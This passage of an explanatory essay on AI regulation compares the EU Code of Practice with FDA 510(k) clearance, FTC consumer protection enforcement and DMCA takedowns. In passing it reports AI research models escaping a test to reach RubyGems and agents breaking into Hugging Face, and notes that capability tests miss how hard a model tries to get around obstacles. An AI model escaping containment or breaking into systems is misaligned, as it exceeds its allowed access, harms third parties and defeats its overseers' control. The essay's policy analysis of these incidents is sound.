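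The Commission could focus on the company's obligations for the models it does sell. Stanciuc reports that officials might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept their promises under the Code to reassess risks after serious incidents. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems. If the Act required that report, the Act must cover at least some of what happens in testing, though OpenAI may dispute that the report was required.

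OpenAI could also object to a fine because the break-in at Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission's powers began. An order to restrict the research model would achieve nothing, because OpenAI has already shut it down. Pandit thinks regulators should instead consider what would prevent the next incident, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. The Act would support such an order much more clearly if legislators added internal use of the most capable models as a trigger. California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo cites, already refers expressly to internal use.

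### Clearing medical devices by comparison

American device law reduces regulators' work in a different way. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured thousands of women. The law required *premarket approval* for the most dangerous new devices, which meant that makers had to give the FDA scientific evidence that a device was safe and effective. But thousands of devices were already on sale, and Congress did not want to remove them all while the FDA reviewed them, or to give their makers a monopoly.

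The US Medical Device Amendments of 1976 allowed a new device onto the market if it was "substantially equivalent" to one sold before the law passed. The maker had to notify the FDA under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the procedure its name. The earlier device is called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technology, or different technology that does not raise different questions of safety and leaves the device at least as safe and effective. Since 1990 the Act has expressly allowed a maker to use a predicate that the FDA had cleared by comparison with an earlier device.

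The 510(k) procedure was meant to be transitional, but it became the normal way for moderate-risk devices to reach the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) review. Because clearance established equivalence rather than safety, the Court let an injured patient sue under state law. Its 2008 decision blocking patients' claims concerned fully approved devices, so patients injured by cleared devices still had a remedy.

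Small differences can add up to a large one over a chain of comparisons. Suppose the FDA accepts a new device as equivalent if its failure rate is no more than 3% higher than its predicate's, a difference too slight for a small study to detect. After 20 generations the failure rate could be 81% higher than the original's, even if every comparison was accurate. The original may not have been safe either, since nobody had to test the devices of 1976.

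### The metal hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, obtained clearance in 2005 for the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball moving in a metal cup. The company did not have to run a clinical trial. As patients walked, the surfaces could shed cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and many patients needed a second operation. DePuy recalled the hip in August 2010. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips of two types worldwide. About one in eight needed replacement within five years. In 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle claims from some 8,000 American patients.

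Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced the hip's predecessors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2013) through a chain of equivalence claims covering 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy had combined features from different earlier devices, so no single one provided evidence that the whole design worked. Some of the predecessors had left the market because too many failed, but newer devices still relied on them.

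By then the FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the procedure. Its 2011 report concluded that 510(k) clearance could not test safety and effectiveness as long as the legal standard was equivalence. It recommended that Congress replace the procedure with one that evaluated devices before sale and monitored them afterwards. The committee had too little data to tell whether most cleared devices were dangerous. The FDA replied that it should keep the procedure, and Congress never replaced it. The agency later required full approval for metal-on-metal hips.

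Defenders of 510(k) reasonably argue that most changes to a device are small, and that a full trial for each would delay improvements and cost far more than it was worth. A patient may be better off with a slightly improved infusion pump this year than with a fully tested one in five years. Comparing a new device with an earlier one works as long as the differences are minor and the earlier device has a good record, but neither was true of the hip.

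### AI devices and recalls

More than 95% of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised came through the 510(k) procedure, and most analyse medical images. In *The Lancet Digital Health* (2023), Urs Muehlematter and colleagues mapped their predicates, the earlier devices to which new ones are compared for clearance, and found that more than a third of cleared AI devices could be traced back to devices without AI. Software that learns from examples can fail on patients who differ from those in its training data, a problem that a conventional predicate may never have had.

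In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues found that 60 of the 950 AI medical devices they examined, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

These figures do not prove that full approval would have caught the faults. A recall may mean only that the company sent out a software fix, and more users will find more of a product's errors. But the early recalls suggest that some makers discovered faults through use on patients that they could have discovered in a trial. Congress has since adapted the procedure to software with a 2022 law that lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that a company can update its AI within agreed limits without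 a new submission. That seems to suit constantly changing software better than the EU's rule for existing high-risk systems, which rewards a company for leaving its design unchanged.

### Models "similarly safe" to earlier ones

The Code of Practice also uses comparison to save work. A developer of a model with systemic risk must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, but can skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on tests of relevant dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

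Part of the parallel with 510(k) is close. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, just as devices already on the market in 1976 could serve as predicates. The developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, but this is a weaker requirement than having evidence that they are acceptable.

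The Code protects better against drift than American device clearance does. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, so a developer should not be able to build a long chain of models that each passed only by comparison. In the 3% example, the drift would stop after one step. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because of a serious incident, the developer has six months to find another or treat its model as a new one. American device makers, by contrast, have continued to use recalled devices as predicates.

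The scoring rule also excludes most new frontier models from the exemption, because developers build them to be more capable than the last generation. The exemption will mainly help smaller and cheaper versions, for which a lighter check makes sense. Here the Code is stricter than the 510(k) process, under which the FDA cleared a hip implant that differed substantially from the earlier devices its clearance relied on.

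The comparison is weakest for behaviour. If the older model answers every question on a hacking test, the newer one cannot score higher, even if it is far better at hacking. A test of ability also does not show how hard a model will try to get around an obstacle, which was the problem at Hugging Face. The Code counts known differences in behaviour, but a developer will know about them only if it has looked for them. The developer also judges for itself whether the comparison holds and reports its reasons to the AI Office, whereas FDA staff decide on a 510(k) application before the device goes on sale.

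Ardaugh and colleagues could trace the metal hip's history because the FDA publishes information about the predicates it accepts. Signatories of the Code must normally publish a summary of a model's safety report where this would help to reduce systemic risk, but not for a model they judge similarly safe to a reference model. If a series of such judgments goes wrong, outside researchers will have no comparable record to trace. Requiring developers to publish the reference model's name and both models' scores would add very little to their work.

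## Consumer protection law

When an AI developer publishes its safety results, it makes claims that a regulator can check. In the United States, the main regulator of such claims is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy. Companies do not need the FTC's approval to sell a product, but it can act when they mislead or unfairly injure consumers. It can therefore act on a false promise about AI even if no model has hurt anyone.

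The FTC gets this power from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The original 1914 Act prohibited only unfair methods of competition. In *FTC v. Raladam* (1931), the Supreme Court stopped the agency from acting against the seller of an obesity cure because the FTC had not shown that the advertisements hurt competitors. Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in 1938 so that the FTC could protect consumers too.

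### Deception and unfairness

The FTC has used the same test for deception since 1983. A company's representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and it must be *material*, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that any particular consumer was deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes.

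In April 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025), independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance. A detector is useful only if it is accurate, so the claim was clearly material.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement.

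Congress wrote this test into the Act in 1994, after the FTC's use of a looser one had provoked a backlash. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked it as a "great national nanny", according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from using unfairness as a basis for rules on children's advertising, and the agency adopted a stricter test later that year.

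### One safety claim under both tests

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays household bills. The company promises in its advertising that it tests every version to make sure the agent never spends money without approval, but it skipped the test for the latest version.

Deception is easy to establish because the company made an express claim, a reasonable customer would believe it, and it affects whether people buy the agent and how closely they watch it. The FTC would win even if the agent had never misspent any money.

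If the advertisement had not mentioned testing, the FTC would probably have to rely on unfairness. Suppose the agent has 2 million customers, and 0.5% of them lose an average of $120 each year to payments they did not approve. The losses total $1.2 million, and the FTC counts small losses to many people as a substantial injury. Customers could not reasonably avoid the loss because they cannot see the company's tests, although this might change if they had ignored an obvious spending limit in the app. Suppose testing would cost $400,000 a year and delay useful updates, which would cost customers 25 cents each, or $500,000 in all. Skipping the tests saves $900,000 and does $1.2 million of harm, so it is unfair. If the company refunded a third of the losses, the harm would fall to $800,000 and skipping the tests would no longer be unfair.

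A company can cure deception with disclosure. Deception is a gap between what consumers expect and what they get, so a company that has stopped testing its agent can either resume testing or, more cheaply, tell customers clearly that it has stopped. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, but a prominent notice would end the deception without making the agent more reliable. Under the unfairness test, a notice helps the company only if it lets consumers avoid the injury.

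A company can also protect itself by making no promises, which gives developers a reason to publish less about safety. Laws that require them to publish weaken this incentive. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, so a company that ignores its framework can be held to what it published.

Both tests concern consumers, but many of the people at risk from AI are not consumers of it. Suppose the bill-paying agent guesses a password and wrecks an electricity company's billing system. The advertisement about spending is still true, so it deceived nobody. The unfairness test would cover households that lose money, even if they have never used the agent. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a website liable for letting fraudsters create cheques on strangers' bank accounts. The test is much harder to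 apply to the electricity company's own losses. The FTC sometimes treats small businesses as consumers, but a large utility is very different from the people Congress meant to protect in 1938.

Danger to the public at large is even harder to address, because the FTC must show that injury has happened or is likely. The most helpful precedent is a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors, some models of which could spray hot fuel when the driver loosened the fuel cap. There was only about one serious burn for every 100,000 tractors, but the FTC found the company's failure to warn drivers unfair because the burns were severe and a warning was cheap. The agency could use the same reasoning against a developer that omits a cheap safeguard against a rare disaster, but it would have to rely on forecasts rather than a record of actual injuries like the one it had in the tractor case.

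### Privacy by settlement

The FTC has already used Section 5 to build a regulatory system for one new technology, the internet. Congress never passed a general privacy law, but when websites began to post privacy policies in the late 1990s, the FTC treated each policy as a promise and breaking it as deception. Later it also treated poor data security as unfair, whether or not the company had promised anything.

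Nearly all these cases ended in a *consent order*, a settlement in which a company accepts duties, usually for 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. The company avoids a long case, and the FTC gets rules for that company without persuading a judge. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the orders work like judge-made law. An order binds only the company that signed it, but lawyers study each new one to learn what the FTC will tolerate and advise other clients accordingly.

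Lawyers treat the FTC's consent orders much like judge-made law, but the orders lack one of its main safeguards, a court that has to hear both sides and explain its decision. A consent order records what one company was willing to accept, so some of the FTC's theories went untested for years.

In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then made some of it public. The final order, in 2012, required Facebook to be honest about privacy, obtain consent before overriding users' settings, and have an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years. The assessments continued while a personality quiz collected data about the people who took it and their friends, and the data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

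In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before, for violating the order. It was by far the largest privacy penalty the FTC had ever obtained. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it left the company's business model unchanged and released it from other claims. The maximum penalty at the time was $42,530 per violation, so $5 billion was the maximum for about 118,000 violations, far fewer than the 87 million people whose data may have leaked.

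### What the FTC cannot do

Facebook paid a penalty because it broke an order it had signed earlier. The FTC cannot obtain a penalty for most first violations of Section 5, but it can when a company breaks an existing order, an FTC rule or certain other statutes, such as the children's privacy law or the Take It Down Act on intimate images posted without consent. A first case against an AI developer would therefore usually end in an order, with a penalty of up to about $53,000 for each later violation. Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order, and an AI developer will have replaced its models many times in that period.

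The FTC used to ask federal courts to order refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC relied on allows injunctions but not refunds. The defendant, a payday lender, escaped an order to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still win a case before its own administrative judge and then ask a court for refunds if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, but that route takes much longer.

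FTC orders also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, because it required a "reasonably designed" security programme without specifying what the company had to do. An order requiring an AI developer to run a reasonable safety programme could fail for the same reason.

The Act also leaves out most nonprofits, because it covers companies that operate for their own profit or that of their members. That makes little difference to OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT through a for-profit company that a nonprofit controls. But if an independent nonprofit published the weights of a powerful model with misleading claims about the model's safety, the FTC might have no authority to act.

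Consumer protection law partly covers models that a company uses only internally, which existing law usually doesn't reach. If a company tells customers that it keeps its research models off the internet, that claim can be false even if the company never sells those models. The FTC would still have to show that the claim was material. Someone choosing a writing assistant is unlikely to care how the company contains a different model, although the break-in at Hugging Face probably made more customers care.

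### False claims about AI and the Rytr order

The FTC's early AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated advertising. In September 2024 the agency announced five together as Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay, which had promised customers a "robot lawyer," agreed to pay $193,000. Three other businesses had sold people online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable. These were ordinary deception cases, and a false claim about AI is no harder to prove than a false claim about other products.

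The fifth company, Rytr, sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. A user typed a few words, and the tool returned a review with details the user had not supplied. Rytr had not misled its own subscribers, but the FTC alleged that it had given them the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the review service. The FTC invited comments on the settlement for 30 days (*Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2024) and then made it final. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025.

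In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and cancelled the order. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and it concluded that the 2024 complaint had not shown a violation of the Act. The dissenters had a fair point, since a user could correct a draft review before posting it. But the developer of a general-purpose model is in Rytr's position whenever a user uses the model to harm someone else. By cancelling the order, the FTC gave up its clearest precedent for holding a toolmaker responsible for its users' deception.

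Consent orders have also required companies to delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had let users believe it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on. It then used some of the pictures to train its own face recognition system. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum delete the system as well as the pictures. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar duty on the company behind a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent.

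Deletion works as a deterrent because the company loses what it gained from the data. Deleting a frontier model could destroy an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, which might make judges reluctant to order it and companies unwilling to settle. It would also leave any copies outside the company in place. In these cases the companies had obtained the training data wrongfully, so ordering a developer to delete a model because the developer had lied about its safety would go well beyond them.

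### The proposed statement on accuracy

In 2025 the administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a bill. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed several agencies to act against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act displaces state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order's main example was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems.

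On 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, the FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal and asked for comments. By then, Colorado had replaced its law.

The FTC's theory is that AI companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems will try to give users accurate answers. Under this theory, a company breaks that promise if it secretly trains a model to pursue some other aim, such as an ideological one, but not if the model makes mistakes because of technical limits. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* reports that the FTC cites data suggesting that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them, which supports its argument that the promise is material.

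Suppose a landlord in Denver asks a chatbot to rank flat applicants by how likely they are to pay the rent. The developer, worried about liability under Colorado law, has adjusted the model so that its rankings do not disadvantage any racial group. In the FTC's view, the developer may have deceived the landlord, who expected the best prediction, and wanting to obey state law is no defence. The developer could avoid the problem by disclosing the adjustment. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, and it is unclear whether a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

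The civil liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) object on constitutional grounds, arguing that there is no neutral version of a model for the FTC to protect. A model is of little practical use after only its initial training, so developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on human judgments about which answers are better. The groups say those choices are expression, and the FTC may not decide which of them are accurate. They compare this to an agency requiring newspapers to carry a disclaimer whenever it thought ideology had affected their reporting. A later administration could also use the same power against what a model tells people about climate or vaccines.

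Kevin Moriarty, who advised the previous FTC chair, reads the proposal more narrowly. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), he observes that the proposal applies to claims about a model, not statements by one, so a company could sell an openly partisan chatbot as long as it did not imply that the chatbot was neutral. He sees little constitutional problem when a company expressly and falsely advertises neutrality, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. He sees a much larger problem when the FTC decides for itself what a chatbot implicitly promises.

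Moriarty also sees a conflict with the tractor case, in which the FTC's lawyers argued that selling a tractor implied it was reasonably safe. The agency rejected that argument because it could make almost any silence deceptive, and relied on unfairness instead. If selling a chatbot implies that it has no hidden aims, the FTC has revived much of the argument it rejected in 1984. Moriarty adds that users might equally expect their data to be secure, or product recommendations to serve their interests and not an advertiser's. A future FTC could add that users expect a company's agents not to attack strangers. A proposal meant to protect developers from state regulation could therefore support far more federal regulation.

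The argument for displacing state law is weaker. Congress did not say in the FTC Act that the Act overrides state consumer law, so it displaces a state law only if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's aims. A developer can obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing its adjustments, so the agency has to rely on obstruction. Moriarty notes that courts have narrowed that theory since the 1988 decision the FTC cites, and that Ferguson himself called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Arnold & Porter suggest a better argument, that state laws press developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. But the FTC offers disclosure as the solution, so it would be hard for the agency to argue that disclosure cannot work.

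EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argue that only Congress can displace state AI laws, and that companies that break those laws are more likely to be deceiving people than companies that comply. The FTC's 2–0 vote to publish a proposal does not change any state's law, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) says a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. Such a statement can still influence companies that would rather not test the question in court. Ferguson himself has criticized agencies that "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement", a remark the think tank TechFreedom (2026) quotes in a letter to the FTC.

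Some other commenters were open to the FTC's premise. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical advice. That seems right, though it doesn't fully answer the objectors. Few of them would defend a company that deceived patients by secretly tuning its chatbot to favour a sponsor's drug. They object to the FTC's choice of ideology as its example.

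Comments closed on 31 July, and no final version had been reported as of early December 2026. Colorado's revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Developers may therefore have to start complying without knowing whether the FTC will treat their compliance as deception.

### Subpoenas and state lawsuits

By the autumn the FTC was also investigating whether AI companies had been careful enough. News of the investigation came out on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy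 policies and marketing (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that the FTC also planned to make executives testify.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, which needs a claim to compare with the facts. The other documents could matter more in the long run. The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands if a company refuses, so it may learn what the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident did not cover. It is less certain that the agency could act on what it learns. The hacked organisations were not OpenAI's consumers in any ordinary sense, so the agency would need either a false safety claim that mattered to customers or an injury to individuals, such as people whose data the agents exposed.

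Also on 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under state consumer protection laws, most of which resemble Section 5. The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing. Idaho's complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms.

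The claims about children fit consumer protection law well, since families used the product and relied on what OpenAI said about it. Idaho's claim about a danger to civilisation fits poorly. Even if the danger is real, ChatGPT subscribers did not buy protection from it, and an accurate warning on the website would answer the charge of deception without reducing the danger.

State attorneys general have remedies that the FTC lacks, including penalties for a first violation. Iowa's law allows up to $40,000 for each violation and Arizona's up to $10,000 for each wilful one. If an Iowa court counted one violation for each of 5,000 teenagers who had seen a misleading safety claim, the maximum would be $200 million. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue OpenAI, has also asked for an injunction. An injunction could change the product much sooner than a penalty could, for example by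 requiring age checks.

OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that OpenAI's chatbot for teenagers has safeguards on self-harm, violence and sexual content. OpenAI introduced that version only in August, so the states may be suing over a product that has already changed. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

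The states suing OpenAI are following a method that worked against social media companies. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The case against OpenAI has much less support so far. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Arizona's attorney general is the only one of the eight who is not a Republican. California's later suit relies partly on its Unfair Competition Law. These lawsuits do not depend on state AI statutes, so they could continue even if the White House succeeded in displacing all of those statutes.

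### Flexibility and instability

The FTC changed direction on AI several times in under a year without any change in Section 5. In December 2025 it cancelled the Rytr order to relieve AI companies of a burden. In July 2026 it proposed to treat some of their efforts to obey state law as deception, and in October it demanded records of their safety failures. Ferguson's position has also changed. In January 2025 he opposed sending a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, saying the complaint's use of Section 5 conflicted with the First Amendment. Attorneys general who sued Snap at about the same time alleged that the company had falsely called its chatbot safe for children. Moriarty finds it hard to reconcile that dissent with the 2026 proposal, although the Snap complaint remains secret and Ferguson may have had reasons that outsiders cannot see.

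Flexibility has advantages. The FTC opened an investigation of rogue agents within months of the first incident without needing new authority from Congress, even though no legislator had imagined such agents in 1938. The test for deception has also been stable for more than forty years, so a company that tells the truth about its products has little to fear from it under any administration. The Workado case would probably have come out the same way under either party.

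The instability comes from what the test leaves to the FTC's judgment, particularly what a chatbot implicitly promises and how far a toolmaker is responsible for what its users do. Few court decisions limit that judgment, because companies usually settle. Lawyers could rely on twenty years of privacy orders issued under both parties, but the FTC cancelled one of its first AI orders about a year after issuing it. In March 2025 the president also dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, who were the most likely to publish dissents, so companies now have less warning of what a different majority might do.

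State enforcement provides some continuity, because state attorneys general can keep bringing cases when federal policy changes. But a developer may also face several interpretations of similar statutory language. If a court accepted the FTC's theory that its view of consumer expectations preempts conflicting state law, a new FTC chairman could change the rules for the states as well.

Congress has allowed penalties for a first violation before, in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. The FTC has enforced the law under every president since, and in 2019 it reached a $170 million settlement with Google and YouTube. A similar statute on AI safety claims could require developers to publish their test results and penalize them the first time they publish false ones.

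## Copyright's notice-and-takedown procedure

The Take It Down Act of 2025, another law with penalties for a first violation, requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI-made fakes, posted without the consent of the person shown. Its procedure comes from copyright law. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) lets a copyright owner get a film, song or photograph taken off a website by sending a notice, without going to court.

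### Section 512 step by step

In the 1990s, copyright owners argued that a company hosting infringing material should be liable for it, as a publisher would be. Internet companies replied that nobody could check millions of posts the way a magazine editor checks articles. Section 512 settled the dispute with what the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls a "grand bargain". A host that acts on owners' notices receives a *safe harbour*, meaning immunity from damages for what its users post, and does not have to monitor its site.

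Suppose a photographer finds her picture of a bridge on a stranger's blog.

1. **Notice.** She sends the blog's host a signed notice that identifies the picture and where it appears, and states her good-faith belief that the use is unlawful.
2. **Removal.** The host must remove the picture "expeditiously" and tell the blogger. The Act sets no number of hours.
3. **Immunity.** The host then owes the photographer no damages. It is also safe from a claim by the blogger if it follows the remaining steps.
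4. **Counter-notice.** The blogger may reply that the removal was a mistake. He must give his name, address and telephone number and accept that a federal court can hear a case against him.
5. **Restoration.** The host must put the picture back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the photographer tells it that she has sued.

The blogger takes more risk than the photographer because he must state under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake, whereas she must swear only that she is authorized to act for the owner. He also loses at least two weeks, even if he is plainly right. In October 2008, weeks before the presidential election, YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign advertisements after copyright complaints.

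The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that a host may ignore a takedown notice but then risks losing its immunity. The procedure therefore depends on how much hosts fear a copyright suit.

### Why hosts remove almost everything

Suppose a disputed home video earns its host $2 a year in advertising, which the host would lose by removing it. The host's lawyer is 99% sure that the video is lawful, and only one in a hundred owners would sue if the host refused to remove it. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work in a case of wilful infringement. The expected cost of keeping the video is 1% of 1% of $150,000, or $15, more than seven times what the video earns. The lawyer would have to be about 99.9% sure before keeping it made financial sense, and that figure excludes the cost of defending a lawsuit, which the host would pay even if it won.

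Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen hosts and notice senders and found this reasoning throughout the industry. Four services said they removed everything listed in the notices they received. Another, which had a board to review doubtful cases, described each refusal as "betting the company". Some hosts with loyal communities of users did resist notices, because wrongful removals would drive those users away.

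Counter-notices do little to correct the imbalance. Only one of the companies interviewed received more than a handful a year. One copyright enforcer sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices, five of them from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites that did not expect anyone to sue them there. Counter-notices are rare partly because many notices are correct, but hosts also said that ordinary users were too frightened to reply. Users who send a counter-notice must give their address, which can be dangerous. One host reported cases in which allegedly abusive men sent copyright notices about their ex-wives' pictures to learn where the women lived.

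Under the Act, a sender who "knowingly" misrepresents that something infringes is liable for damages. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz put a 29-second video on YouTube of her young children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music, which managed Prince's copyrights, had assigned a legal assistant to search YouTube for Prince's songs every day, and the assistant included Lenz's video in a notice that listed more than 200. The assistant's guidelines did not mention *fair use*, the rule that permits some copying without a licence. YouTube took the video down in June. Lenz's first counter-notice failed because she had left out the perjury statement. She then found a lawyer who worked for free, sent a second counter-notice, and got the video back in mid-July.

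Lenz sued Universal, and in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But it also held that a sender is not liable if it sincerely believes the use is unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable. Lenz could seek nominal damages, a token sum, without proving that she had lost money. One judge would have ruled for her outright, because Universal admitted that it had not considered fair use. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after the video went up. A sender who wrongly has material removed will therefore usually owe nothing, while a host that wrongly leaves it online can owe $150,000.

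### How often notices are wrong

Urban and colleagues also measured the quality of notices, using a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million that companies had submitted to Lumen, a public archive, between May and October 2013. Law students compared each request with the material it complained about. In one request in 25, the two did not match at all. The record industry's British trade body, for instance, had reported a film called *House of Usher* as a song by the singer Usher. About 28.4% of requests raised questions about their validity, such as possible fair use or a failure to identify the work clearly.

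In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, a much higher share, 70.2%, raised such questions. One individual had sent more than half of the requests, all apparently invalid. Without her requests, the figure was 36.8%.

The 28.4% figure is uncertain. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the requests went mostly to Google, and Google did help pay for the research. The researchers acknowledge that Google received 99.4% of the notices in their data and that the archive excludes YouTube. Sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the larger doubt is whether requests to a search engine resemble those to other sites. Some of the questionable requests may also have been valid. On the other hand, the figure may be too low, because the researchers gave senders the benefit of the doubt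 in the 26% of cases where the page had disappeared, and Google had left out some of the requests it rejected. The one-in-25 mismatch rate is the safest number to rely on, and it implies more than four million misdirected requests in six months.

In 2021 YouTube reported that more than 8% of the videos people asked it to remove through its public form were targets of abusive requests, a far higher share than among requests from copyright owners it had vetted. The volume of requests has also grown. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, notes that an early study found only 734 notices to Google over several years beginning in March 2002. By late 2024 Google had received requests to remove more than ten billion web addresses from its search results.

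Copyright owners also complain, mainly that users repost a film as soon as a host removes it. In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress intended had tilted against owners. Both sides can be right, since a notice can frighten a parent who posted a home video without stopping a determined pirate.

### The Take It Down Act

Victims of intimate-image abuse used section 512 for years because it got images taken down. But only a copyright owner can send a notice, and the copyright usually belongs to whoever took the picture. Victims could therefore get a selfie removed but not a photograph taken by a former partner, and they would rarely own the copyright in an AI-made fake.

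In October 2023, classmates used AI "nudify" tools to turn ordinary pictures of two American high school students into sexual ones. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the Take It Down Act, said that Snapchat took about nine months to remove images of one victim and acted only after he intervened. Congress passed the Act with support from both parties, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

One part of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. It covers AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The other part, in force since 19 May 2026, adapts the copyright procedure.

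| | Section 512 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Copyright owner or agent | Person shown or their representative |
| Deadline for removal | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Other copies | Those the notice identifies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Duty to tell the person who posted it | Yes | No |
| Counter-notice | Yes | No |
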